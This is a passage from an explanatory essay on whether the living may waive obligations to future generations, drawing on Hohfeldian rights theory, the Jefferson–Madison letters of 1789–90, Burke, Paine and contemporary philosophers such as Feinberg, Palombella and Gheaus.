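# Whether a present generation may waive obligations owed to future generations

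## What it means to waive an obligation, and who the present generation is

Many people believe that those alive today have obligations to people who do not yet exist, such as an obligation to leave them a habitable climate. Whether a present generation may waive these obligations is a question in moral and political philosophy that also matters to constitutional law and the governance of new technologies. The ordinary way of ending an obligation does not seem to fit this case. A lender may forgive a debt, but the borrower and the neighbours may not, however many of them think the borrower has paid enough. Future people are in the lender's position, and because they do not exist yet, it is unclear who, if anyone, can waive the obligations owed to them.

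In a debt, the borrower is the obligor, the person or body that owes the obligation, and the lender is the claim-holder, the person or body to whom it is owed. The lender also has the power of release, which is the authority to end the obligation by choice. Using that power, as when the lender forgives the debt, is called a waiver, or release.

Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist, distinguished a claim from the power to release someone from the corresponding duty, though the same person usually holds both. In his scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) presents it, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A has a power if and only if A can change her own or someone else's claims, duties and other entitlements. A neighbour who invites you into his home uses a power of this kind to waive his claim that you stay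 off his property, which ends your duty to stay off it. A person has an immunity, in Hohfeld's terms, when others cannot change her entitlements. A lender, for example, has an immunity against the borrower and the neighbours, who cannot waive her claim to repayment. Much of the dispute about future generations is over whether the unborn have a similar immunity against the living.

Promises have the same structure. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), held that the person who receives a promise gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor in some specific matter. Joseph Raz, who developed Hart's idea, defined such powers as abilities to change duties and rights by acts intended to have that effect. On that definition, a waiver must be deliberate. A lender who forgets to send a reminder has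 not waived the debt, and people who do not yet exist do not waive obligations by being silent.

### What a waiver is not

Repealing a law is one of several other things that lighten an obligor's burden and can be mistaken for a waiver. Repeal ends a legal duty, but a moral obligation behind the law may remain. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977) considered a society with no laws against homicide. He argued that its members would still have a moral right not to be killed, and with it a powerful claim on the legislature to pass such laws. Likewise, a parliament that repeals a limit on carbon emissions removes a legal restraint, but the repeal alone does not show that anyone has been released from what they owe to their descendants.

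A revision changes what an obligation requires but keeps its purpose and the protection it gives its beneficiaries. If a lender and borrower agree on weekly payments instead of monthly ones, the borrower still owes the debt. A government that moves nuclear waste to a store at least as safe as the old one has revised its obligation to the people who will live nearby. A change that halves their protection is a partial release, even if its drafters call it a revision.

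People sometimes break obligations with a good excuse, or even a full justification. In Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard smashes the window of a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner compensation, which Feinberg took as evidence that the owner's right remained in force throughout. If the owner had given him permission, he would owe only thanks. The same test applies between generations. People who burned coal because they had no other way to survive a winter may have done nothing wrong, but they could still owe something to those who inherit the damage. They would not owe it if someone with the authority to release them had done so.

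Feinberg also distinguished giving a right away from forfeiting it, which means losing it through one's own fault or offence. Future people have not forfeited any rights, since they have not done anything yet.

Consent to a risk is closer to a true waiver, but it covers only the person who consents. A climber who accepts the danger of a climb gives up her own claim. Feinberg defended a wide authority to consent in this way, but only "where the interests of others are not directly involved" (quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*). Even if every adult on earth accepted some risk, their consent would not cover children or anyone born later.

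Waiving an obligation also differs from discovering that there was no obligation to waive. A borrower who finds an old receipt showing that he has already paid does not need forgiveness. Some philosophers argue that future people cannot have rights, and if they are correct, the living owe them nothing that anyone could waive. Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, leave that dispute open but point out that even then there might be impersonal duties, which are owed to no one in particular. An argument that future people have no rights would therefore not show that the living may do as they like.

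### Generations overlap

The terms "the present generation" and "future generations" suggest two groups that are never alive at the same time, and theorists sometimes model them that way. Steiner and Vallentyne define a generation as everyone born at exactly the same time, assume in their core case that no two generations overlap, and let people come into existence as adults. They acknowledge that these simplifications set aside important issues.

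Real generations overlap. A child born in 2026 may know a great-grandmother born in the 1930s and may live to meet people born in the 2100s. If the present generation means everyone now alive, its membership changes every minute as people are born and die. If its members waived an obligation today, the waiver would have to bind a baby conceived next week, who had no part in it and will soon belong to the same generation as those who made it.

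Children further complicate the question of who the present generation is, because they are alive and have claims but cannot vote. A child has a claim against abuse even if nobody has promised anything, and everyone else has the matching duty. Feinberg (1974) writes in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* that the next generation is "already here in the persons of our children". A vote of all adults is therefore not a decision by the whole present generation. However, a child who is six in 2026 turns eighteen in 2038 and can then decide which of her claims to press and which to waive, provided that nobody has done anything irreversible in the meantime.

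People who have been conceived but not yet born fall between the living and the future people discussed here. Feinberg described the rights the law gave them as mostly placeholders. An unborn child could have a right to property that took effect at birth and lapsed if the child died before then, and a child injured in the womb through someone's negligence could sue after birth through a proxy, a person authorised to act on the child's behalf.

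Future people, meaning those not yet conceived, cannot speak for themselves or vote. They will be able to accept or reject what earlier people did, but often only when it is too late to keep the obligation.

### Forgiving one's own debt and forgiving someone else's

It also matters who owes the obligation. If there is an obligation to leave a habitable climate, the present generation owes it. If the living voted to waive it, they would be releasing themselves, like a borrower who declares his own debt forgiven.

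The overlap between generations complicates this. A woman of twenty-five who expects to live into the 2080s owes something to those who come after her, and her elders owe something to her. She can waive what her elders owe her, but not what she and they together owe to people born in 2090. Feinberg gives a similar case. If every citizen has a claim to live in an educated society, then a child's duty to go to school is owed to all the other citizens, and they, not the child, decide whether to release him from it.

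Suppose an AI developer has promised to build its systems safely. Here the obligor is a third party, and the promise is owed to the living and to everyone who will later have to live with the results. A release by the living would at least not be a case of debtors forgiving themselves, but they are only some of the beneficiaries. If three sisters have each lent their brother a thousand pounds, and one is at sea and out of reach, the other two can forgive only the two thousand pounds they lent. Safety often can't be divided into shares as easily as money. If a dangerous system could harm people for decades, the developer cannot confine the danger to those who agreed to it, so a release that covered only the living would be of little use to the developer.

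Not everyone who benefits from an obligation holds a claim to it. If your spouse has a winning lottery ticket, you may have a strong interest in the payout, but you have no right that the lottery pay your spouse. Similarly, a promisor owes performance only to those who received the promise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises. An AI developer's promise to a government could protect people born in 2100 even though nobody promised them anything. Showing that those people hold a claim would take a further argument.

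### Four questions for any claimed release

Anyone who argues that the living have released, or may release, an obligation that protects future people has to answer four questions: whose claim it is, who may release it, whether anyone can act for an absent claim-holder, and within what limits.

The first question is whose claim it is, because some duties have no claim-holder. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may do wrong, but she wrongs nobody in particular. Breaking a duty to a specific person wrongs that person and normally calls for apology and compensation. If the duty to preserve a habitable climate is impersonal, no one, now or later, holds a claim as a lender does, and it is hard to see where a power to waive the duty would come from.

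Knowing who holds a claim does not settle who may release the obligor. An infant has claims but cannot waive them, and outsiders can sometimes lift a duty, as when a bankruptcy court discharges debts that the creditors never forgave. The book chapter *Rights' Elusive Relation to Powers* argues more generally that third parties can perform impersonal counterparts of waiving, so one cannot work out to whom a duty is owed by asking who can lift it. The rule that the neighbours cannot forgive the debt therefore normally holds, but it may have exceptions. In Raz's view, people have a power over duties only where it is valuable for them to have it. This suggests that anyone who thinks the living can waive duties owed to future generations would have to explain why it is valuable for the living to have that power.

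A separate difficulty is that future people are absent. Steiner and Vallentyne observe that it is strictly impossible to obtain consent from people who are not alive at the same time, so any waiver would have to come from a proxy. Feinberg thought that future people have plenty of proxies, who genuinely represent interests that future people are sure to have, such as interests in fertile soil and fresh air. But he had in mind proxies who press a claim. He noted that in the typical case of representation, the person represented may decide to waive a right and instruct the agent accordingly, whereas a small child can give no such instruction. A proxy can demand clean air for someone knowing only that the person will breathe, but would need some further authority to give it up on that person's behalf, and it is not obvious who could grant that authority.

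Many people think that even a claim-holder who is present and competent cannot waive the right not to be enslaved. Feinberg described "mandatory" rights, which their holders have no choice about exercising, with a child's right to education as the standard example. He found the idea paternalistic when applied to adults. Proxies usually face tighter limits than the people they act for. For example, an adult may give his house to a friend, but a trustee who manages a house for a six-year-old generally may not give it away.

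## Jefferson and Madison on whether one generation can bind another

On 6 September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister to France, asked James Madison whether "one generation of men has a right to bind another", a question he thought nobody had yet asked on either side of the Atlantic. In the same letter (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*), he answered that it has no such right, and that public debts, laws and constitutions therefore lapse after nineteen years. Madison disagreed with most of this in his reply of 4 February 1790 (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*).

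Both letters are about burdens that the dead pass to the living. Neither discusses whether the living may release themselves from a duty to later generations, so any conclusion about that is an inference. The letters are still relevant, because a generation that cannot bind its successors may also be unable to give away what belongs to them.

Jefferson was thinking about constitutions at the time. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner, 2025) describes a meeting in Paris in early 1788 at which Jefferson, the Marquis de Lafayette and Thomas Paine discussed the new American constitution. By the summer of 1789 the French were preparing their own. Lafayette was drafting a declaration of rights for France, and Jefferson had urged him to mention what later generations were entitled to, according to an editor's note reprinted with both letters in *Jefferson and Madison on the right of succeeding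 generations* (lamescholar, 2024).

Jefferson's starting point was less original than he suggested. Natural law writers had treated the earth as a common gift to mankind since at least the seventeenth century, and Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, considers much of the letter commonplace for its time. Jefferson needed several further premises to get from this idea to a limit of nineteen years.

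### Jefferson's premises

Jefferson began with a principle he took to be self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a thing and take its fruits without consuming it. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may eat or sell the apples but not sell the trees for timber. Jefferson added that the dead have "neither powers nor rights" over the earth.

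Jefferson concluded that a landholder's rights end when he dies. His land goes back to society, which may pass it to his wife, his children or a creditor. Whoever receives it has a right to it only under society's laws, not a natural right. For the same reason, the landholder has no natural right to make the next occupant pay his debts. If he had one, he could "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come", and the land would then belong to the dead.

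Jefferson argued that a generation may not charge the land with debts that outlast it, because no individual may do so and a group can have no more rights than its members have between them. His premise about groups is open to doubt. A company can borrow for fifty years and still owe the money when every original shareholder is dead, because the company itself has survived. Someone who thinks a nation outlives its citizens in the same way will not accept that its powers are only the sum of theirs.

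Jefferson argued, in effect, that no single political body continues from one generation to the next. He knew that heirs who take over an estate usually have to pay its debts, but he called this rule "municipal only, not moral". A society can make such a rule because it has authority over the individuals concerned and can assign a dead man's field to his creditor, but nobody has that authority over two whole generations. Between them there is "no umpire but the law of nature", and by that law "one generation is to another as one independant nation to another". On this view, the French of 1789 were no more liable for their grandparents' debts than for Spain's.

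### Where the nineteen years come from

To work out how long an act could last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at twenty-one and die at fifty-five, just as the next generation comes of age. Its members could take on a debt lasting up to thirty-four years at age twenty-one, thirty-three years at twenty-two, and only one year at fifty-four. Steiner and Vallentyne use a similar simplification of generations.

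Real generations overlap, so none ends on a particular day. Jefferson dealt with this by relying on majority rule. He reasoned that an act of society expresses the will of the majority of its adults, so it could last until most of the people who were adults at the time had died.

Jefferson estimated how long that takes from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gives the ages at which 23,994 people died. He supposed a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and live to the ages in the table. Births and deaths balance, so the number of people of each age stays the same. The edition that lamescholar reprints gives Jefferson's figures as follows.

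| Jefferson's imagined society | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Births each year | 23,994 |
| People of all ages | 617,703 |
| Time until half of everyone now alive has died | 24 years 8 months |
| People who reach twenty-one each year | 10,675 |
| People over twenty-one | 348,417 |
| Time until half of those over twenty-one have died | 18 years 8 months |

The figures are for a population with very high child mortality. Dividing 617,703 people by 23,994 births gives an average life of just under twenty-six years, and fewer than half of all children reach twenty-one. Those who reach it live about thirty-three more years on average (348,417 divided by 10,675), which is close to the thirty-four years in Jefferson's simpler model.

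The last row gives the limit on how long a debt can bind. Suppose all 348,417 adults vote for a loan today. After eighteen years and eight months, about 174,200 of them have died, and the same number of new adults have replaced them. From then on, the original voters are a minority. Jefferson rounded the period to nineteen years and concluded that not even a whole nation assembled could validly extend a debt beyond it.

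The number of years it takes for half of the adults alive on any given day to die depends on how long people live, and Jefferson noted that it would vary with climate and occupation. If everyone came of age at twenty-one and lived to exactly eighty, it would be twenty-nine and a half years.

Even with the right number, Jefferson's rule gives young people little protection. It stops a dead majority from governing the living, but it allows adults to burden children for almost two decades. A woman who was twenty when the adults voted for the loan had no say in it, yet she helps to pay for it until she is thirty-nine. By the eighteenth year, she and others who were too young to vote on the loan make up almost half of the adults.

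### The loan from Genoa

Jefferson tested his conclusion on two imaginary loans. In one, Louis XIV and Louis XV have borrowed 10,000 milliards of livres from lenders in Genoa in the name of the French nation. At 5 per cent, the yearly interest is 500 milliards, which Jefferson supposed to be the entire income from land in France. He asked whether the French of his own day would have to leave the country and hand it over to the Genoese, and answered that they would not, because they had the same natural right to the soil as earlier generations.

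In the other case, Louis XV and his contemporaries ask the Genoese for money so that they can "eat, drink, and be merry in our day". The loan carries no interest for nineteen years, after which France must pay 12 5/8 per cent of the original sum every year for ever.

Jefferson explained this odd rate in a footnote. If the lenders charged 5 per cent and added the unpaid interest to the debt each year, a loan of £100 would grow over nineteen years to

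100 × 1.05¹⁹ ≈ £252.70,

or £252 14s in the money of the time. Interest at 5 per cent on that larger sum is about £12.63 a year, or roughly 12 5/8 per cent of the original £100. The lenders therefore lose nothing by waiting. The borrowers, meanwhile, get to spend the money and pay nothing until the year in which most of them are dead. Everyone involved in the bargain does well out of it, and the whole cost falls on people who had no part in it. Jefferson asked whether those people would be obliged to pay for what their predecessors had "eaten, drank, and squandered", and answered, "Not at all."

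Jefferson did not tell France to default on its existing debt. He thought the interest was only a two-thousandth part of the country's income from land, so whether to pay was a question of honour or expediency. But he wanted the French constitution to void any part of a future public debt still unpaid after nineteen years. Lenders would then know the risk, and governments would find it harder to borrow for wars.

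### Why Jefferson thought a power of repeal was not enough

Jefferson applied the same limit to legislation. He wrote that "every constitution then, and every law, naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that anyone who enforces either for longer does so by force and without right.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that if the next generation can repeal any law it dislikes, it is as free as if the law had expired. He replied that offering repeal as an equivalent already admits that the next generation has a right to be free of the law. He also denied that repeal is equivalent. It might be, he wrote, if a majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment", but no form of government allows this. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery and personal interest lead representatives astray.

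If a legislature does nothing, a law that lasts until repealed stays in force, while a law with a fixed term ends. Suppose most voters want to abolish a tax on salt, but its beneficiaries control one of the legislature's two chambers. If the tax lasts until repealed, they can block the repeal. If it expires after nineteen years, they have to win over the other chamber to renew it. Entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law, would add to the obstacles Jefferson listed.

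Expiry would work the same way against laws that protect future people. If a law against felling a forest lapsed every nineteen years, a timber company would need the support of only one legislative chamber to block its renewal. The protection would end even though nobody had decided to end it. On Raz's account, a waiver must be deliberate, so such a lapse would not release anyone from any moral duty underlying the law.

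### Madison's answer

Madison called Jefferson's idea a great one, but did not think it "in all respects compatible with the course of human affairs". He divided the acts of a political society into constitutions, laws containing commitments that a legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws. He thought Jefferson's argument was strongest against constitutions and ordinary laws, where the objections to it might be only practical.

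A constitution that expired every nineteen years would never acquire the respect that people give to old institutions, and Madison thought that even a rational government benefited from that respect. Each expiry would encourage new factions, and might leave the country with no government if people failed to agree on a replacement in time.

Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so they too would disappear at the end of each period unless the legislature renewed those laws in advance. Madison expected violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property and people who wanted a new one. The value of property would fall as the date approached. A farmer in the eighteenth year would have little reason to plant an orchard, while shrewd speculators could profit from the uncertainty.

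Madison's theoretical objection concerned commitments that a legislature cannot revoke, and public debts were his main example. He argued that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, they have a title to it only in its natural state. If earlier people drained a marsh to make a farm, for example, nature gave their descendants only the marsh. Those who benefit from the improvements made by the dead therefore owe something for them, which Madison called "a charge against the living". He thought they could settle this charge only by carrying out the wishes the dead had attached to the improvements.

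Some debts also benefit the people who inherit them. A nation that borrows to repel an invader spares its descendants the evils of conquest, which can last for generations. Madison suggested that Americans had taken on their public debt mainly for posterity, and that nineteen years might not be enough to repay such debts.

Madison concluded from this that obligations may descend from one generation to another as long as the debits against the living "do not exceed the advances made by the former", meaning the dead. Suppose one generation leaves its successors a harbour worth £100 million and £60 million of unpaid loans for building it. The successors gain overall, so the debt is fair. If the generation had spent the £60 million on banquets, the successors would receive nothing in return and the debt would fail Madison's test. He would therefore have had to reject the second Genoese loan as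 well. He admitted that few of the burdens nations inherit would pass this test.

Madison's argument is most convincing for benefits that successors would almost certainly want and could not have arranged for themselves, such as the defeat of an invasion before they were born. One objection is that a benefit nobody asked for does not create a debt. A man who paints his neighbour's fence while she is away, for example, cannot bill her for it. But she could have refused the offer or hired someone else, and people not yet born can do neither. The argument is much weaker where the dead attach conditions of their own, for example that only members of their church may farm a marsh they drained.

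Madison also questioned how Jefferson could rely on majority rule. As Madison understood Jefferson's argument, an act of society binds only people who have expressly declared their will, and only for nineteen years. He asked what gives a majority the right to bind a minority. He thought the right came from an agreement people make for convenience, not from the law of nature, and that every decision needs unanimous consent until they make that agreement. People who come of age later were never asked to agree, so unless their silence counts as consent, even a vote taken the day before they came of age does not bind them. Society would then have to obtain express consent from each new adult, about twenty-nine a day in Jefferson's imagined society, or pass every law again unanimously.

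Madison's solution was tacit assent, the doctrine that people may accept established laws without saying so, and that others may infer their acceptance "where no positive dissent appears". This is a serious difficulty for Jefferson, because his nineteen-year limit on laws depends on the majority's authority over everyone else. But Madison applied tacit assent to people who have reached "ripe age" and could object. Future people cannot object yet, so their silence is no evidence that they agree. Whether people can consent to an act retrospectively is a separate question.

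Jefferson did not change his mind, and in an 1813 letter to his son-in-law, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Wayles Eppes*, he still described the soil as "the gift of God to the living". Conner judges that the long life of the American constitution has fulfilled Madison's hopes. Its survival may answer the worry about whether a constitution can last, but it does not show that later Americans were obliged to keep it.

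In *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the legal scholar Ilan Wurman draws on Madison's point about improvements. He treats the constitution itself as an improvement made by the dead, and so as creating a debt for those who benefit from it. This goes further than Madison, who made the point about debts and other irrevocable commitments and opposed expiring constitutions on practical grounds.

### What the letters imply about duties to later generations

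Jefferson's argument gives the living considerable freedom from commitments made by the dead. On his view, a law passed in 1990 to preserve a forest for ever would have expired in 2009. He likewise held that the nation could repurpose land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges, and that compensating its holders would be "a question of generosity and not of right".

An endowed hospital, however, also serves patients who are not yet born. Jefferson discussed whether the nation could override the original gift and what it owed to those who currently held the land. He did not ask whether the future patients had any claim, although this is the closest his letter comes to the question of releasing a duty owed to later people.

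Jefferson's first premise, by contrast, can be read as limiting how the living use the land. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, an article from the Constitutional Law Foundation, explains that in Jefferson's time usufruct allowed any use of a thing that did not injure its substance. The common law also prohibited waste, which the jurist William Blackstone defined as spoiling or destroying houses, gardens, trees and similar property in a way that harmed whoever was due to receive it next. The article concludes that Jefferson required each generation to pass on the land undiminished. It also identifies topsoil loss as the modern problem to which his arguments apply most literally. Monticello's *Generational Debt*, a page from the museum at Jefferson's former home, likewise takes him to mean that the living have a right only to what they can fairly use in their lifetimes.

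Jefferson's wording does not fully settle whether the living may use up the land. He also wrote that the earth belongs to each generation "fully, and in their own right", and that the living may manage it "as they please, during their usufruct". When he worried about people eating up the usufruct, he meant debt, not soil erosion. But his reason for rejecting inherited debt applies to erosion as well. If one generation mortgages all its land for ever or strips it of soil, the next gets no benefit from it, so it would be strange to forbid only the mortgage.

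If usufruct does limit the living in this way, they may let the forest law of 1990 lapse, but destroying the forest may still be wrong. The limit did not come from the law, so it remains when the law lapses. The living cannot vote to release themselves from it, just as a tenant who may not fell his landlord's oaks cannot grant himself permission. Jefferson described the buyers of hereditary offices and perpetual monopolies as having bought "what the seller had no right to convey". The same would be true of anyone who accepted a release from the living for a duty owed to later generations.

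Jefferson claimed that generations are like independent nations. If each generation is a society of its own, it cannot waive what it owes another. If France owes money to Genoa, the French assembly can refuse to pay, but only Genoa can forgive the debt. Similarly, a generation that owes its successors clean rivers could pollute the rivers but could not release itself from the duty. The argument needs this claim because Jefferson also wrote that a dead man's land reverts to "the society", whose only members at any given moment are the living. If one continuing society owned the land, perhaps its present members could consent to damage on its behalf.

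Comparing generations to independent nations helps identify who could release a duty between them, but it does not prove that the duty exists. Jefferson used the comparison to deny an obligation, and independent nations may owe one another very little. Nations can also protest, sign treaties and retaliate, which later generations cannot do to earlier ones. The comparison is even less exact because generations overlap, with no border between them.

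Madison's test of debits and advances is also incomplete when applied to later generations. Suppose a sea wall costs the living more to maintain than it saves them, but will protect a town in 2100. Between the dead and the living, the debits exceed the advances, so the living owe the dead nothing. That calculation leaves out the people of 2100. If it included them, abandoning the wall might count as a burden the living imposed on them for nothing in return. Madison did want some restraint of this kind. Near the end of his letter, he wrote that he would be glad to see the United States adopt Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation", to stop it from placing unjust or unnecessary burdens on its successors.

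### Burke, Paine and the French Declaration of 1793

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British politician Edmund Burke counted the dead and the unborn as partners in the state along with the living, because its aims take many generations to achieve. He accepted that society is a contract, but distinguished it from contracts for "objects of mere occasional interest", which the parties may dissolve when they please, such as a partnership to trade pepper and coffee.

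If the unborn are partners, the living cannot dissolve the partnership alone, just as two of three business partners cannot normally sign away the third's share. This supports the idea that the living cannot waive their obligations to future people. But Burke, who was writing against a revolution, also counted the dead as partners. If the living needed every partner's agreement, they could never reform anything fundamental. One can accept his point about the unborn but not the one about the dead, because what the living do will determine how future people live.

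Burke also claimed that after the revolution of 1688 the English had renounced any right to choose their own kings, for themselves and all their posterity. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could have the authority to give up a right for people not yet born, since each generation must be as free to act for itself as those before it. Jefferson had argued that the dead cannot impose debts on the living, and Paine's reply shows that by the same reasoning a generation cannot surrender its successors' rights.

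*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* compares Madison's point about land with one in Paine's later pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Both men distinguished the earth from the improvements people make to it. Madison used the distinction to explain what the living owe to the dead. Paine argued that landowners own only the improvements and owe the community a ground rent for the land itself. He wanted to use part of the rent to pay a fixed sum to everyone who reached adulthood. On that view, each new adult has a claim to a share in the earth, and nothing in Paine's argument suggests that earlier landowners could have given up that claim for them.

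Article 28 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1793 put the principle into a constitutional text. It states that a people always has the right to review, reform and change its constitution, and that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. French voters approved the declaration and the accompanying constitution in July 1793, but the constitution never took effect. The article allows the living to repeal protections they have inherited. It is less clear whether it allows a repeal with irreversible results, since later generations would have to live with a decision they could not change.

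## To whom the obligation is owed, and what that means for release

When Jefferson compared two generations to independent nations, he assumed that the later one was a separate party to which the earlier one might owe something. But the obligation to look after the world for later people could be owed to those people, to living people who care about the future or will raise children in it, to a nation or humanity that outlasts its members, or to no one. Two people who agree that a river should stay clean may therefore disagree about who could give permission to pollute it.

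### If future people hold the claim

Feinberg approached the rights of unborn generations by asking what sorts of things can have rights. He thought the Taj Mahal cannot, because it has no wishes or aims and so nothing can be good or bad for it. Some people may have a duty to keep it in repair, but they look after it for the sake of people who value it, whereas a trustee who manages money left to a dog protects the dog's own welfare. Feinberg concluded that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests.

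People living five centuries from now will have interests that people alive today can damage. Nobody knows who these people will be, but Feinberg did not think this mattered. If you see shadowy figures in the distance and can tell only that they are human, you have a duty not to throw bombs at them.

This establishes only that future people are the kind of beings that can have rights. To conclude that they actually have rights, Feinberg also needed the moral premise that the living should conserve the environment for their descendants' own sake. Someone who thinks we should conserve it only out of respect for nature could accept the rest of his argument and still deny that future people have rights.

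Feinberg called these rights contingent because they depend on the people coming into existence. He imagined everyone freely agreeing never to have children again. The end of the species would be a tragedy, he thought, but it would violate nobody's rights, since no one would be born to be wronged. The living would then be free of their obligation to future people without anyone having waived it. But if a single couple broke the agreement, their child would have the same claim to soil and air as anyone else, and people who had used up both, believing they were the last, would have wronged that child.

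In Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Inter-generational Justice*, the economist Wilfred Beckerman objects that unborn people cannot have rights because they cannot have anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies that future people will have rights when they exist, even if they have none today, that those rights will depend on the interests they have then, and that what we do now can damage those interests.

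Steiner and Vallentyne illustrate the point with a woman who is certain to come into existence tomorrow as an adult. Someone sets a bomb today that will kill her. They think it at least arguable that the bomber wrongs her, even though she had no rights when he set it. If so, she cannot waive her right not to be killed until she exists, and by then the bomb is already set.

### Whether having a right includes the power to waive it

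Philosophers disagree about what rights are for, and the answer affects who can waive them. On a choice-protecting theory, also called the will theory, rights give people control over how others treat them. Nieswandt, in *Authority and Interest*, summarises this as the view that to have a right is to be able to enforce or waive someone else's duty. Hart, who held a theory of this kind, called the right-holder a "small-scale sovereign" over the other person's duty.

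On the will theory of rights, future people have no rights against the living because they have no control over what the living do. On the usual version of the theory, young children have no rights either. The living still could not waive future people's rights for them, because there would be no rights to waive.

On an interest-protecting theory, rights protect what is good for the people who have them, so future people can have rights because they will have interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this theory, being able to demand or waive something is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a right to it. Infants, for example, have claims they cannot waive. The theory leaves open whether someone else could waive those claims, but a baby's inability to waive a feed does not by itself give a babysitter the power to do so.

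Libertarians have usually rejected the interest-protecting theory because it might allow others to force a competent adult to exercise or give up smoking for her own good. Steiner and Vallentyne therefore discuss a "choice-prioritising" theory, which protects both choices and interests but puts choices first. On this theory, if you have a right that others not do something to you, they wrong you by doing it in either of two situations:

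- you have validly refused, or
- you have not validly consented, and the act is against your interests.

If someone pushes you out of the path of a lorry you have not seen, you have neither consented nor refused, but the push does not violate your rights, because it is good for you. Future people have not consented or refused either, so whether an act violates their rights depends only on their interests. In their case, the theory therefore gives the same results as the interest-protecting one.

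Suppose a town council wants to fell an old wood. If disease would soon kill the trees anyway, felling them may not be against the interests of future residents, and the council needs no release from them. If felling the trees is against their interests, only their own valid consent could keep the council from wronging them, and they cannot give it before the council acts. The consent of present residents makes no difference in either case.

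Thinking of a future generation as a single creditor can also be misleading. *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations* (Herstein, 2009) argues that a generation is just many people who happen to be alive at the same time, like the passengers on a train. If the train breaks down, each passenger is delayed, but the group suffers no further harm. On this view, claims belong to people, not generations. Even if most people alive in 2100 did not mind polluted rivers, they could waive only their own claims, not those of the people who did mind.

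Herstein prefers to speak of types of future people, because it is not yet settled which individuals will exist. Similarly, a law that gives every tenant a right to a working boiler covers someone who signs a lease next year, although nobody knows today who that will be.

### What the living may dispose of

In *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights*, Palombella (2023) uses the interest-protecting theory to argue for a direct limit on what the living may decide. His first principle is that each generation may dispose of its own present. Because it makes no moral difference when people are born, later generations must be able to dispose of their own present to much the same extent. From this he derives a second principle, that nobody may dispose of other people's future.

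Palombella applies these principles to threats to the basic conditions of human life, such as global warming and nuclear devastation. He regards protection from such threats as a matter of justice, which is not at the disposal of either sovereigns or "the will of the People". The living therefore could not waive it, even by a unanimous vote.

Palombella keeps the principle narrow partly because he worries about paternalism. The living should not decide what a good life will be for people in 2200. However, those people will need a habitable planet whatever they value, and the living can protect it without choosing values for them.

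Palombella acknowledges that his principle might forbid nothing, because every generation inherits some sort of present and can do what it likes with it, however poor it is. He answers that it makes no sense to speak of people disposing of a barely livable world. That is plausible for a nuclear desert, but less serious losses are harder to classify. If one generation fishes cod to extinction, its successors can still live well and shape their own world, but they can never decide to have cod. Palombella's principle does not settle whether the living were entitled to make that decision for them.

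### If living people hold the claim

Gheaus (2016), in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, argues that the living have a duty of justice "concerning—but not owed to—distant future generations". They owe it to children who are already alive, and distant generations benefit from it without having a claim to it. Her argument therefore avoids the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that an act wrongs people who would never have existed without it.

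Gheaus starts from the premise that every child has a right, against everyone, to adequate life prospects. She argues that for anyone who could be an adequate parent, those prospects include the chance to raise children justly, which requires resources such as clean air, water and energy. To raise children justly, parents must also leave them enough to raise their own children justly. The same holds for each later generation, so today's adults owe today's children a world that can support adequate lives indefinitely.

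Suppose adults leave enough for only two more generations. Today's children must then either give up parenthood or raise children who will themselves have to stay childless or raise families without enough for an adequate life. Gheaus compares today's children to Ann, whom Mary takes on a surprise holiday to a place with only enough drinking water for the people who live there. Ann has to go thirsty or take someone else's water, and she has a complaint against Mary for putting her in that position.

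The argument is less convincing over very long periods. If resources will run out after forty generations, a child born today can expect to raise children and see grandchildren in comfort. Gheaus would say this child still has to pass on an unjust choice. But the people of the forty-first generation seem to have a much stronger complaint, and her argument does not rely on it.

Gheaus offers a variant of the argument for people who don't want to be parents or who doubt that parenting is a fundamental interest. It is based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people depend psychologically on the existence of others after them. If we thought we were the last generation, we might lose interest in most of our projects. On this view, every child would need there to be a next generation, whether or not she became a parent.

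On either version, the claim-holders are alive, so some of them can release the adults who owe them the duty. A thirty-year-old woman who has decided not to have children could waive her own claim to the resources for raising them. But her neighbours would still have theirs, and a six-year-old cannot waive his. People are born every day, so there is never a time when everyone with such a claim is old enough to waive it.

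Today's children would also be limited in what they could waive as adults. They could give up their own chance of parenthood. But if they had children anyway, each child would have a right to adequate life prospects under Gheaus's first premise, and the parents' release would not affect that right.

The duty would be much easier to release if adults owed it only to one another, a view Gheaus attributes to Joseph Mazor. All living adults could then end the duty by agreeing to release each other, even though people born in 2100 would still need clean water. An obligation owed only to those who care about the future would be weaker still. If a developer promised the members of a conservation society to leave a marsh alone, the members could release the developer whenever they lost interest in the marsh. Anyone who thinks the marsh should still have some protection would need another claim-holder,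 or a duty that does not require one.

### If a lasting people holds the claim

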